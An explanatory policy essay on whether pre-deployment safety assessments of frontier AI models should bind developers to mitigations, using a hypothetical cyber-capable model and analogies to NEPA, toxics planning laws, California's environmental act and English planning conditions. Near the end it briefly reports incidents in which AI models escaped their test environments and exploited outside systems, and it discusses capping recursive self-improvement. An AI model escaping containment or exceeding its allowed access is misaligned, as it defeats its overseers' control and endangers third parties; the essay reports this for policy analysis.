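# Binding mitigation commitments in pre-deployment safety assessments of frontier AI models

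## What a pre-deployment assessment is and what it can demand

A pre-deployment assessment is a developer's structured account, made before it releases an AI model, of the harm the model could cause and the safeguards in place. The practice centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and on severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Several US laws set the threshold at models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A mitigation is any measure that makes such a harm less likely or smaller. Developers can limit who uses a model, filter out dangerous requests, or protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A thief who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

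The leading developers already carry out pre-deployment safety assessments, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. People disagree about what an assessment should do, and their positions range from only recording the expected harms to obliging the developer to adopt particular safeguards.

To compare those positions, suppose a developer has trained a model named Larch, and tests suggest that it may give real help to cyberattackers. The developer still wants to release Larch, and proposes to restrict access to its strongest cyber abilities, monitor how customers use it, and protect its weights more strongly than those of earlier models.

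### From possible harms to a decision

The assessment starts with threat modelling, which means identifying the ways harm could come about. For Larch, the developer would ask who the attacker is, what they want to break into, and at which step they would get stuck without help. The answers shape the rest of the assessment, because a developer worried about novices will run different tests from one worried about professional criminals.

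Then the developer tests what the model can do. The ideal test is a controlled experiment, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes for biological and chemical weapons. Researchers would give basic equipment to two groups of determined people without expertise, give only one group the model, and see who succeeds. Nobody can run that experiment, because success would mean producing and releasing a weapon, so developers use approximations that range from laboratory tasks with harmless stand-ins to sets of written questions. The tests that are simplest to run are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from dangerous, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

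Cyber abilities are easier to test directly, because a model can attack real software inside a sealed environment. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026 and the nearest real counterpart to Larch. The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* that, with the production safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor scored 78.5%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Results like these can establish a danger but are much worse at ruling one out. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that a model that lacks an ability in the test may have it in a slightly different setting or after further training, and concluded that decisions which rest on a model's inability need large safety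 margins.

Assessors then compare the model's abilities with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which further safeguards become necessary. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. The comparison is often inconclusive. On 7 August, OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By Astra's release on 3 September, OpenAI had settled the question, and its *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra as the company's first Critical model. Several developers had already applied heightened safeguards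 as a precaution after a "cannot rule out" finding in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

Choosing mitigations means matching them to the ways harm could occur. For Astra, OpenAI isolated the testing environments, restricted network access, encrypted the weights and added monitoring, and it paused work on the model that did not meet the new security requirements. The version on general release will review code for weaknesses but refuses to write demonstration attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes opening the advanced abilities to a group of testers first and to more defenders later. Larch's three safeguards also address different risks. Restricted access is meant to keep out customers who would misuse the model, monitoring to detect misuse by approved customers, and protection of the weights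 to prevent theft.

The residual risk is what remains after all this. To estimate it, the developer tests again with the safeguards on, usually by hiring a red team to try to get around them. Suppose the red team extracts working attack code from the restricted version of Larch after two days. There is no agreed way to decide whether that is good enough. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk, or for linking a capability to a risk level and a risk level to a mitigation. Aviation and nuclear power have explicit numerical limits to help with that judgement, but developers' policies for frontier AI typically don't.

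At present, the developer normally decides whether to release a model, release it with limits, wait, or stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that the risk is acceptable. The decision can also arise earlier. A stage condition is a requirement that a model must meet before it passes to the next stage, which may be further training or internal use (use within the developer's own organisation).

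### The documents and their readers

Four kinds of document come out of this process, and people outside the field often confuse them.

| Document | What it covers | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models: which capabilities trigger which safeguards | The developer | The public, governments, and the staff who apply it |
| System card | One model or family at release: training, test results, safeguards | The developer, often with results from outside testers | Customers, researchers, the public |
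| Risk report | The models in use on a given date and the overall risk from them | The developer's own experts; senior executives approve it | The board, staff, sometimes outside reviewers; the public gets a redacted version |
| Safety case | One system in one setting: an argument that it is safe enough | The developer | An independent reviewer, then whoever decides, such as a board or a regulator |

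The framework stays in place from one model to the next, while a system card is published with a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date as the release, and its chapters cover topics from training data and internal deployment to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals) and tests by outside evaluators. Risk reports, as the table uses the term, are Anthropic's format. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models. Each report must analyse the risk that remains after mitigation and explain whether the benefits justify it. A system card for Larch might therefore list the three safeguards and their test scores, while a risk report would also have to justify the decision to go ahead.

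A safety case involves a stronger claim still. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Test results alone do not meet the definition, and neither does proof that the developer followed its own framework, because the safety case must also show why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. For Larch, that means arguing that restricted access is enough to keep the risk acceptable, which is much harder than showing that the restriction is active.

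Nuclear power and aviation have long relied on safety cases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say they give false assurance, although most practitioners consider them effective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) attempts to rebuild AI safety cases on established safety assurance practice and to cover a system's whole life, not only its deployment.

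### If-then commitments and the Seoul summit

A commitment that ties a safeguard to a test result is called an if-then commitment. In the Carnegie Endowment's formulation, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. One such commitment for Larch is that if the model can help a person of modest skill break into a well-defended network, only customers whose identity the developer has checked may use that ability.

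Anthropic dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to 19 September 2023. A week later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals, explained the general idea behind such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer would state what level of capability it could handle with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop scaling up until the protections improved. The attraction was partly political. People who expected catastrophe and people who thought the worry premature could sign the same conditional promise, since the second group expected the condition to stay unmet. METR wrote that it still expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks. In *Science* on 20 May 2024, Bengio and colleagues similarly asked companies for detailed if-then commitments to cover the period until regulation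 was complete, and wanted regulators to put the burden of proof on developers.

One day later, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu. In the text, which survives in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to:

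- assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation;
- explain how they would keep risks within those thresholds;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could do so.

They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

The last promise on the list sounds strict, but each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. All the commitments are voluntary. Take-up was also partial. Four more companies joined later, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. All twelve contain deployment mitigations. Nine set capability thresholds of the kind METR looked for, nine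 give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

### Four levels of obligation

Governments that want more than voluntary promises can require an "assessment", but the word covers quite different duties. The lightest is a record-only assessment, which requires the developer only to describe the harms. Larch's developer would have to write down that the model may help attackers, how it found this out and who could suffer. It could then release Larch with no safeguards and still comply. Any pressure to do more would have to come from people who read the assessment, whether customers, journalists, insurers or the developer's own staff.

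A developer may also have to describe its planned mitigations. The Larch document would now include the access limits, the monitoring and the protection of the weights, and outsiders could judge whether the plan looks adequate. If the developer drops the monitoring six months later because it costs too much, it has broken no duty, provided the description was honest when written. A requirement to report such changes helps somewhat, because readers learn that the safeguard is gone, but it does not keep the safeguard in place. Anthropic has taken on a version of this requirement for its risk reports. It undertakes either to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy deviations.

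The next step up is a duty to follow the mitigations one has chosen, which makes dropping the monitoring a breach. California's frontier AI law imposes this kind of duty by requiring a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework. But the developer still writes the plan, and a cautious legal department will see that a plan that promises less is easier to follow. If the plan for Larch promises only "monitoring where feasible", a duty to follow it adds little.

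The most demanding duty removes that choice, because someone else sets the mitigation or the level of risk that the developer must reach. A regulator could order Larch's developer to encrypt the weights and require two employees to approve any copy. Or it could leave the methods open and demand proof that the remaining risk is below a limit. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit, under which a system is unacceptable if its probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10^-7 (one in ten million) or more per year. An inspector can check whether the weights are encrypted, though encryption may be the wrong precaution. A risk limit directly addresses the harm people care about, but nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate such a probability for a frontier model, so in practice the developer and the regulator would argue over judgements.

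### The two parts of "binding"

A commitment is binding when breaching it has a legal consequence. That consequence alone does not get a safeguard adopted, because adoption also depends heavily on how specific the duty is, and specificity varies independently of whether the duty is binding.

A statute with heavy fines might require Larch's developer to "take appropriate steps to prevent misuse." A blog post by the developer might promise that "only organisations whose identity we have verified can use Larch to write attack code, and a member of staff reviews every alert within 24 hours." Outsiders with access to the records could check in an afternoon whether the developer keeps that promise, but they could do nothing if it does not. A regulator could enforce the statute, but it would first have to establish what "appropriate" meant for a model of this kind, probably against a developer that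 knows the model far better.

Lawyers place requirements on a spectrum from broad principles to specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) puts "AI systems should be safe and secure" near the principles end and a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol near the rules end. Rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

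That advice rests on stated assumptions, among them that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives diverge from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. It also depends heavily on close oversight, because unless a regulator can look at Larch and say that two days of red-teaming is too little, the developer can count whatever it already planned to do as "appropriate steps".

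## Assessments that only record expected harms

If the law only requires Larch's developer to record expected harms, the developer can still release the model without safeguards. The requirement may nonetheless change what the developer does, because somebody has to look for the harms, outsiders may read about them, and judges and lawmakers may use what they read. Each effect depends on conditions that a law can provide or leave out.

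### How a record can change behaviour

Staff who must describe a model's harms have to look for them, and sometimes they find a problem that is easy to fix. Larch's testers might notice that a contractor can copy the weights. The developer would probably close that gap the same day, because it doesn't want its most valuable asset stolen. It would be slower to act on a finding that its best-paying customers should lose access to the strongest cyber abilities. A duty to look for harms therefore works best when the fix also suits the developer. It also has to apply before the developer has promised customers a release date, and someone who can change the plan has to see the findings.

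Publication adds outside pressure. In 1986 Congress required firms to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports as the Toxics Release Inventory. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes managers who were shocked to learn that their company was at or near the top of the EPA's list of polluters. Those firms set goals, trained staff and began monitoring, although the law did not require anyone to pollute less. The managers could see where they ranked because the plants all reported in the same unit, pounds of a listed chemical. Readers cannot rank AI developers this way if each one tests for cyber abilities differently. Readers also need a way to check the figures and a way to act on them, such as buying from a competitor.

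Courts can also enforce a duty to write an assessment. A judge with no power to order safeguards can still rule that an assessment left out a serious harm, but only if the law lets someone sue, defines an adequate assessment, and attaches a consequence to an inadequate one. Lawmakers can compare assessments from several developers to see which risks recur and which safeguards are already practical, but they need time to do this and the votes to act on what they learn.

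### The National Environmental Policy Act

The United States has used this approach for more than fifty years under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Before a federal agency takes a major action that significantly affects the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement describing the expected harms and the alternatives. Approving someone else's project can count as such an action. NEPA is in one respect an easier case than frontier AI, because the statement is written by a public agency deciding on a project, whereas an AI developer assesses a product it hopes to sell.

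The leading case on mitigation is *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (available on FindLaw). In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service wrote an impact statement of almost 150 pages comparing five levels of development. It expected little harm from the ski runs themselves and more from the building and traffic the resort would bring to the valley below. Smoke from stoves and fireplaces would foul the winter air, and new houses would take over land that the state's largest migratory deer herd needed in winter.

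The Forest Service thought the herd might shrink by 15%. In its comments on the draft, Washington's Department of Game estimated that the herd numbered more than 30,000 and could shrink by more than half, and it expected local businesses to lose more than $3 million a year. The Forest Service summarised the department's estimate alongside its own in the final statement, so readers could see that the experts disagreed.

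The statement covered mitigation in much less detail. The Forest Service listed steps such as zoning to protect the deer's winter range and limits on wood stoves, but described them as conceptual and left the details to the design stage. Most of the steps outside the forest were for the county or the state to take. In July 1984 the regional forester decided to issue a permit for 16 lifts and 8,200 skiers, the second-largest version considered, and told the forest's supervisor to identify mitigation measures and carry them out. Construction under the permit still required a further environmental analysis and an approved master plan.

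Four organisations opposed the permit, and a federal appeals court agreed with them. It ruled that the Forest Service could not call the harm to the deer minor by relying on measures that nobody had developed or assessed, and that NEPA required agencies to mitigate the harms they found. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed on 1 May 1989. It held that an agency must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, because readers cannot otherwise judge how serious a harm is. A harm that a trivial sum would fix is less serious than one that even vast spending would only reduce. But the agency need not adopt a mitigation plan, or even finish one. Justice Stevens wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action", so the Forest Service could lawfully have accepted the loss of 15%, 50% or even 100% of the herd.

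In the valley, only the county and the state could protect the land outside the forest, and the justices thought it would be incongruous for the Forest Service to have no power to act until those governments had decided what to do. The more general reason was that Congress had chosen to impose procedural requirements, and a compulsory mitigation plan would have turned them into requirements about results.

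The justices nonetheless thought the procedure "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision." They expected officials to notice harms before committing money, the public to comment, and other governments to get enough warning to prepare their own measures. According to Kershner (2011), in *The U.S. Supreme Court rules that the Environmental Impact Statement*, the Sandy Butte project stalled for financial and logistical reasons and ended in 1995, so it never tested this prediction, and nobody found out whether the county would have protected the deer.

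If the same rule applied to Larch, the developer would have to explain how much access limits, monitoring and protection of the weights would each reduce the danger. That would provide more information than a list of harms and give critics specific claims to dispute. But the developer could still release Larch without adopting any of these measures. California's environmental statute, by contrast, can make proposed mitigations conditions of approval.

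After *Methow Valley*, opponents of a project could still sue over an inadequate impact statement, and if they won, the project could lose its approval. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025, made such challenges much harder. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, and approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court threw out the statement and the approval because the board had not fully analysed the extra drilling at one end of the railway and the extra refining at the other.

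The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts should give agencies substantial deference on what a statement covers and in how much detail. Agencies need not study the effects of separate projects that a railway might encourage. A flawed statement also does not necessarily require a court to overturn a project's approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project after a fuller analysis. All eight justices who took part agreed on the result, but only five joined this reasoning. Justice Sotomayor, writing for herself and two others, relied on the narrower ground that the law did not let the board refuse a railway because of what customers would ship on it, so studying the resulting harms could not have changed its decision.

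Kavanaugh also complained that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer statements, and that opponents had used NEPA to slow down even wind and solar farms. If he is right, the duty to record expected harms did change behaviour on a large scale, but much of the change consisted of longer documents and delayed projects. The threat of losing an approval gives an agency a strong reason to leave nothing out of the statement, and a weaker reason to reduce the harm.

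*Seven County* would not govern an AI law, and a private developer could not simply claim the deference it gives to public agencies. But the dispute over scope could easily recur. Nearly every harm that worries Larch's testers would reach its victims through an attacker who uses the model, and a developer could argue that the attacker's project is separate from its own. A legislature that wants assessments to cover misuse by customers, or by people who steal the model, would be wise to include such misuse explicitly in the duty.

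### Planning duties that leave adoption voluntary

The best evidence on how much a duty to assess reduces harm comes from American state laws on toxic chemicals, since court cases only establish what an agency may do. These laws required factories to plan how to use or release less of the chemicals, but left them free to ignore the plans.

Massachusetts passed the best-known of these laws, the Toxics Use Reduction Act, in 1989. According to Coglianese and Nash, a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases had alarmed residents, campaigners were pressing for bans on many chemicals, and industry negotiated a planning law to avoid the bans. A factory covered by the act must trace how toxic chemicals move through its processes, look for ways to use less, and report to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify that the resulting plan meets the legal criteria, but the firm does not have to carry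 it out. By 2006, fourteen states had similar laws. This approach is usually called management-based regulation, because the government regulates how managers study a problem and leaves the solution to them.

Only some states had passed such laws, so Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could compare changes in toxic releases at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not. The data covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the research grant behind the study, reports that plants that had to plan cut their releases by 30% more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their processes to create less pollution in the first place. The analysis controlled for differences in other regulation, in residents' environmental preferences,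 and in the plants and firms themselves.

That is a large effect for a duty that leaves adoption voluntary, but it isn't due to planning alone. The fourteen states also required plants to file public progress reports, and four of them required plants to disclose the chemicals they used as well as those they released. A plant may have cut its releases because the plan identified a saving, or because its neighbours and competitors could see its figures. The same research project found no sign that disclosure alone had changed technology in chlorine manufacturing, where plants that had to report to the Toxics Release Inventory were no more likely than others to adopt the cleaner process. This evidence covers only one industry, but it is consistent with the idea that planning has an effect beyond that of disclosure.

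The figures also depend on what plants report. A Massachusetts plant reports a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. Suppose a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals one year. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first and cuts its use of the second to just below the threshold. The public record shows a fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, even if the true total is 995. Stavins and Miller report that this effect may account for up to 40% of the recorded decline in Massachusetts. That upper bound assumes that plants kept releasing the unreported chemicals at the old rate indefinitely. Still, a plant that wants to avoid a planning duty has an extra reason to drop below the threshold, so the 30% could be somewhat too high.

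A second, smaller estimate comes from Bui (2011), *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which followed 7,157 factories from 1988 to 2003 and compared releases before and after states adopted pollution-prevention programmes. Adoption was associated with a drop of 11.5% to 12.4% in a factory's average releases. The drop was about 24% in states that acted early and 5% in those that acted late. This result doesn't contradict Bennear's, because Bui's programmes were mixed and included free technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and fines for failing to report. Bui also credits a 1990 federal law with cutting releases by 65% to 76%, but that figure deserves much less weight because the law took effect everywhere at once and left no unaffected factories for comparison.

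Bui's breakdown by type of programme is more useful than the average. Technical advice and educational outreach reduced releases the most. Fines for not reporting made little difference overall, and lowered reported releases only for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Bui argues that this is because regulators mostly could not check what factories told them. Filing fees were associated with higher reported releases, but factories may have reported more fully rather than polluted more. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty interpreting a rise in reports of dangerous capabilities in the first year of a new duty.

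The Massachusetts act's own record looks better still. *Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey 2011) reports that from 1990 to 2005 a core group of factories cut their use of toxic chemicals by 40% and their on-site releases by 91%, after adjustment for changes in production. How much of the fall the act caused is unclear, because there was no comparison group and factories elsewhere were also releasing less. Massey also works at the institute that helps run the programme.

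The same article reports a survey on how planning worked. Of the 561 factories that filed reports in 2006, 196 answered. About 55% said that carrying out their projects had brought more management attention to environmental practices, and 41% said they had saved money. One factory, acting on an idea from its shop-floor workers, replaced thousands of drums of caustic solution with a bulk tank and saved $70,000 a year in materials. Firms that can choose their own projects tend to choose ones that save money, as this one did. The most common obstacles were technical problems, mentioned by 62%, and cost, mentioned by 55%.

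The first plan was usually the most productive. Seventy percent of respondents always or usually found new options in it, and later rounds produced fewer. Massey cites a 2004 warning from O'Rourke and Lee that without public pressure the programme would probably reach a plateau, because the willing firms would have made their changes and the others would keep filing plans without acting on them.

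According to a model in Stavins and Miller's report, planning duties are cheaper than ordinary regulation when firms differ widely, when the risk is uncertain in extent and hard to measure, and when a regulator would need a great deal of information to write rules. All of this is true of AI developers. The model also requires a strong link between planning and risk reduction, and AI fits that condition less well. Toxic chemicals cost a factory money, so using less of them can pay for itself, but Larch's ability to attack networks is part of what the developer sells. A chemical seller that responded to Massey's survey was in a similar position and complained that the programme essentially reduced its business. A planning duty might therefore do a fair amount for the security of Larch's weights but little to limit access.

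Averages also mean less in an industry with so few developers. If thousands of factories cut pollution by 30% on average, the public benefits even if some of them do nothing. But a single frontier AI developer that files its plan and ignores it could account for most of the remaining danger.

### The criticism of algorithmic impact assessments

People who study automated decision-making have already had a similar argument about algorithmic impact assessments. These assessments describe whom an automated system might hurt, and are written before an organisation uses the system to, for example, rank job applicants or flag benefit claims as fraudulent. Critics argue that they create accountability only if a body outside the organisation can question them, reject them and demand changes. Otherwise, the organisation chooses which harms to count, judges them acceptable, and uses the document to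 make an earlier decision look carefully considered. The public could even be worse off than with no document, if it reassures people who would otherwise have asked questions.

The Uinta Basin railway shows how hard it can be to tell whether a review is a real inquiry or a justification. By Sotomayor's account, the Surface Transportation Board gave the line conditional approval on its merits as transport, then carried out the environmental review and gave final approval. The board kept the power to refuse until the end, and one member dissented. But a reader of the 3,600-page review cannot tell whether a different finding would have changed the vote. According to Massey's summary, Campbell and Levenstein found through interviews in Massachusetts that some "resistant planners" did not promote real reductions. They blamed the programme's limited success partly on the lack of clear state standards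 for a good plan.

Bennear's results count against the broadest form of the criticism. Factories with a planning duty cut their releases even though no regulator could order them to follow their plans. They did face weaker checks, including progress reports that let outsiders compare plants and, in Massachusetts, a certified planner who had to approve the plan. Similarly, an outside reviewer with the power to declare an AI assessment incomplete could not stop the developer from releasing Larch, but could make it awkward to leave out the red team's worst result. The criticism is stronger where the mitigation would cost the developer a lot of revenue, because embarrassment is then unlikely to be enough.

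### The case for disclosure first

Even people who eventually want binding safeguards may prefer to begin with disclosure, because regulators do not yet know which safeguards work. Singer, Bateman and colleagues make a detailed version of this argument about California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November 2026. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. They propose that companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Lawmakers then use the evidence to inform later laws. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

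If a legislature had ordered every developer to install one particular misuse filter and attackers learned to get around it, developers would still have to maintain it, perhaps instead of something better, and could cite it as proof that they had done their duty. Disclosure would let officials compare the filter with the alternatives before making any of them compulsory. The pollution research offers some support for this approach. Stavins and Miller's report suggests that planning duties can bring some improvement fairly cheaply while regulators find out whether a costly standard is worth it.

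How long a bad mandate lasts depends on who can repeal it. For example, NEPA regulations issued under a 1977 presidential order required agencies to write a "worst case analysis" when they lacked important information. After heavy criticism that this overemphasised speculative harms, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality replaced the requirement in 1986 with a duty to summarise the credible scientific evidence. The mistake, if it was one, lasted less than ten years because the body that wrote the rule could also change it. The fear of locking in weak safeguards is therefore a better argument against writing technical measures into a statute than against letting an agency set and revise them.

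Singer and colleagues do not treat disclosure as sufficient. They write that California needs to go beyond SB 53, with stronger arrangements for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces its successors. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. Both companies have a stake in the outcome.

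The "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI included independent checking from the start. Scholars first outlined it in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote at the request of the state's governor, Gavin Newsom. *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models* (Swift, 2025) reported that the scholars found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development and called for both more transparency and independent assessment of potential harms. A law that required only transparency would leave regulators with figures they could not verify, roughly as Bui found with toxic chemicals.

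The disclosure-first argument is weakest on timing, because it does not establish how much evidence would justify a mandate. California's government has already moved towards a mandate. On 18 November 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report, Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards and would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The announcement followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

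Some advocates think even this may come too late. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that full recursive self-improvement might begin as soon as the summer of 2027, and that any limits on it must be in place within three to nine months. If that forecast is roughly right, a law that allows two years for gathering evidence would produce it after the most important decisions had been made. The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature that would have to pass them returns on 7 December.

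## Making proposed mitigations a condition of approval

Some environmental laws go further than NEPA and require the authority that approves a project to impose mitigations as well as consider them. The best-known American example is the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which says that a state or local agency "shall mitigate or avoid the significant effects on the environment" of the projects it approves whenever that is feasible. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA* (Haugrud, 2009), written by a Justice Department lawyer in a personal capacity, quotes this passage and argues that federal law should make mitigation mandatory too.

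### The California act step by step

The duty falls on the agency, so it applies only when an agency has something to approve. Suppose a company asks a county for permission to dig a quarry. If the quarry may significantly affect the environment, the county must prepare an environmental impact report. The report finds that lorries would bring harmful noise and dust to a nearby neighbourhood, and it proposes washing the lorries' wheels, rerouting them, and banning night deliveries.

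The county cannot then note the report and approve the quarry as it stands. For each significant effect it must find, in writing and with evidence, that one of these is true:

- changes to the project will avoid the effect or substantially reduce it;
- the necessary change is the responsibility of another agency, which has made it or should make it;
- specific economic, legal, social, technological or other considerations make the measure infeasible.

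The act defines a feasible measure as one that the company can carry out successfully within a reasonable time, taking economic, environmental, social and technological factors into account. Wheel washing would easily meet that definition. The company might argue that using the other road would cost so much that the quarry could not open. If the county agreed, opponents could ask a court whether the evidence supports that finding.

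The feasible measures become enforceable, usually as conditions of the permit. When the county approves the quarry, it must also adopt a programme to monitor or report on the measures, so that someone is responsible for checking in the fifth year that the wheel washer still works.

If the noise would remain significant even with every feasible measure in place, the county can still approve the quarry, but it must adopt a "statement of overriding considerations" explaining which specific benefits outweigh the remaining harm. Unlike the Forest Service in *Methow Valley*, the county can't accept a harm while leaving feasible measures unused.

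For Larch, a regulator with this duty would find that the model could give serious help to attackers. The regulator would have trouble calling restricted access infeasible when the developer had proposed it, so it would make the restriction a condition of release. It might be years before any developer could protect model weights against a well-funded foreign intelligence service. In that case, the regulator would have to refuse the release or explain in writing why the benefits, perhaps to people defending networks, justified the risk of theft. Most of the argument would be about what is feasible. The developer might claim, for example, that checking every customer's identity would cost it 40% of Larch's revenue, and it would hold most of the figures needed to test that claim.

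### What happened to developers' lists in eastern England

Under English planning law, the developer of a large project submits an environmental statement that includes proposed mitigations, but these do not bind anyone until the local planning authority acts on them. The authority can make a measure a planning condition and serve a notice on the developer if it breaches that condition. It can also negotiate a planning obligation, a legal agreement suited to payments, long-term land management or work outside the site.

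Tinker, Cobb and colleagues (2005), in *Impact mitigation in environmental impact assessment*, measured how often authorities wrote proposed mitigations into planning decisions or agreements. They studied 40 approved applications from four counties in the East of England, dating from 1988, when environmental impact assessments became compulsory, to mid-2003. Twenty-five were for quarries, other mineral workings or waste facilities. The researchers recorded every mitigation proposed in the environmental statements, then checked whether it appeared in the decisions and agreements.

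The statements proposed 1,650 measures. Authorities turned 686 of them (42%) into conditions and 133 (8%) into obligations. They left the other 831 (50%) to the developers' discretion. They also imposed 638 conditions and 92 obligations that the statements had not proposed, which means that nearly half of the binding requirements came from somewhere other than the developers' lists. The pattern varied a great deal by subject:

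| Subject | Proposed and made binding | Proposed but not made binding | Added by the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 139 | 55 | 159 |
| Ecology | 176 | 169 | 70 |
| Water | 106 | 149 | 78 |
| Social and economic effects | 103 | 156 | 98 |
| Air and climate | 93 | 79 | 25 |
| Soil and geology | 56 | 56 | 133 |
| Noise | 52 | 79 | 61 |
| Transport | 51 | 65 | 92 |
| Cultural heritage | 43 | 23 | 14 |
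| All | 819 | 831 | 730 |

On soil and geology, planning authorities added more requirements than the developers had proposed in total. Tinker and colleagues suspect that planners were using official soil guidance that the developers' consultants mostly ignored. Many of the additions on other topics probably came from standard lists of conditions and from other public bodies' comments. Tinker and colleagues also report a suggestion that some developers held measures back so they could appear to concede them later.

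Authorities also had various reasons for leaving measures out. Some proposals had probably become irrelevant because the design changed between the statement and the decision. Pollution law already covered some of the effects on air. An authority may have dropped minor measures to keep the number of conditions manageable, and other measures were too vague to enforce. English authorities can order a developer to build "in accordance with" its environmental statement only if the statement is precise about the measure in question.

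Tinker and colleagues did not judge how much each measure mattered, so a fence counts the same as a new drainage system in their count. They compared documents without visiting sites, and developers may have carried out some of the 831 measures voluntarily. The sample comes from one region and is mostly two kinds of project.

Even so, the results pose a problem for regulation that holds a developer to its own list. Such a rule would have bound these developers to the 831 measures that authorities left out, some of them obsolete, and would have omitted the 730 that authorities added. Longer lists also did little to increase the number of binding conditions. Among the mineral and waste projects, authorities turned about 17 proposed measures per project into conditions both before and after 1998, while the number they left unenforced rose from 11 per project to almost 21. If Larch's developer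 doubled the length of its mitigation plan, the number of binding safeguards might not increase unless a regulator had the staff to review the plan and the expertise to notice what was missing.

Tinker and colleagues considered California's system of monitoring and sanctions as a model for England but noted that compliance there had not always been satisfactory.

### Promises that avoid a full review

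A promise of mitigation can also reduce the scrutiny a project receives. A federal agency that is unsure whether NEPA requires a full impact statement can write a shorter document called an environmental assessment. If the assessment shows no significant harm, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact" and the review ends. Agencies can also issue what lawyers call a mitigated finding, which ends the review of a project that would otherwise cause significant harm if promised measures would bring that harm below the level of significance.

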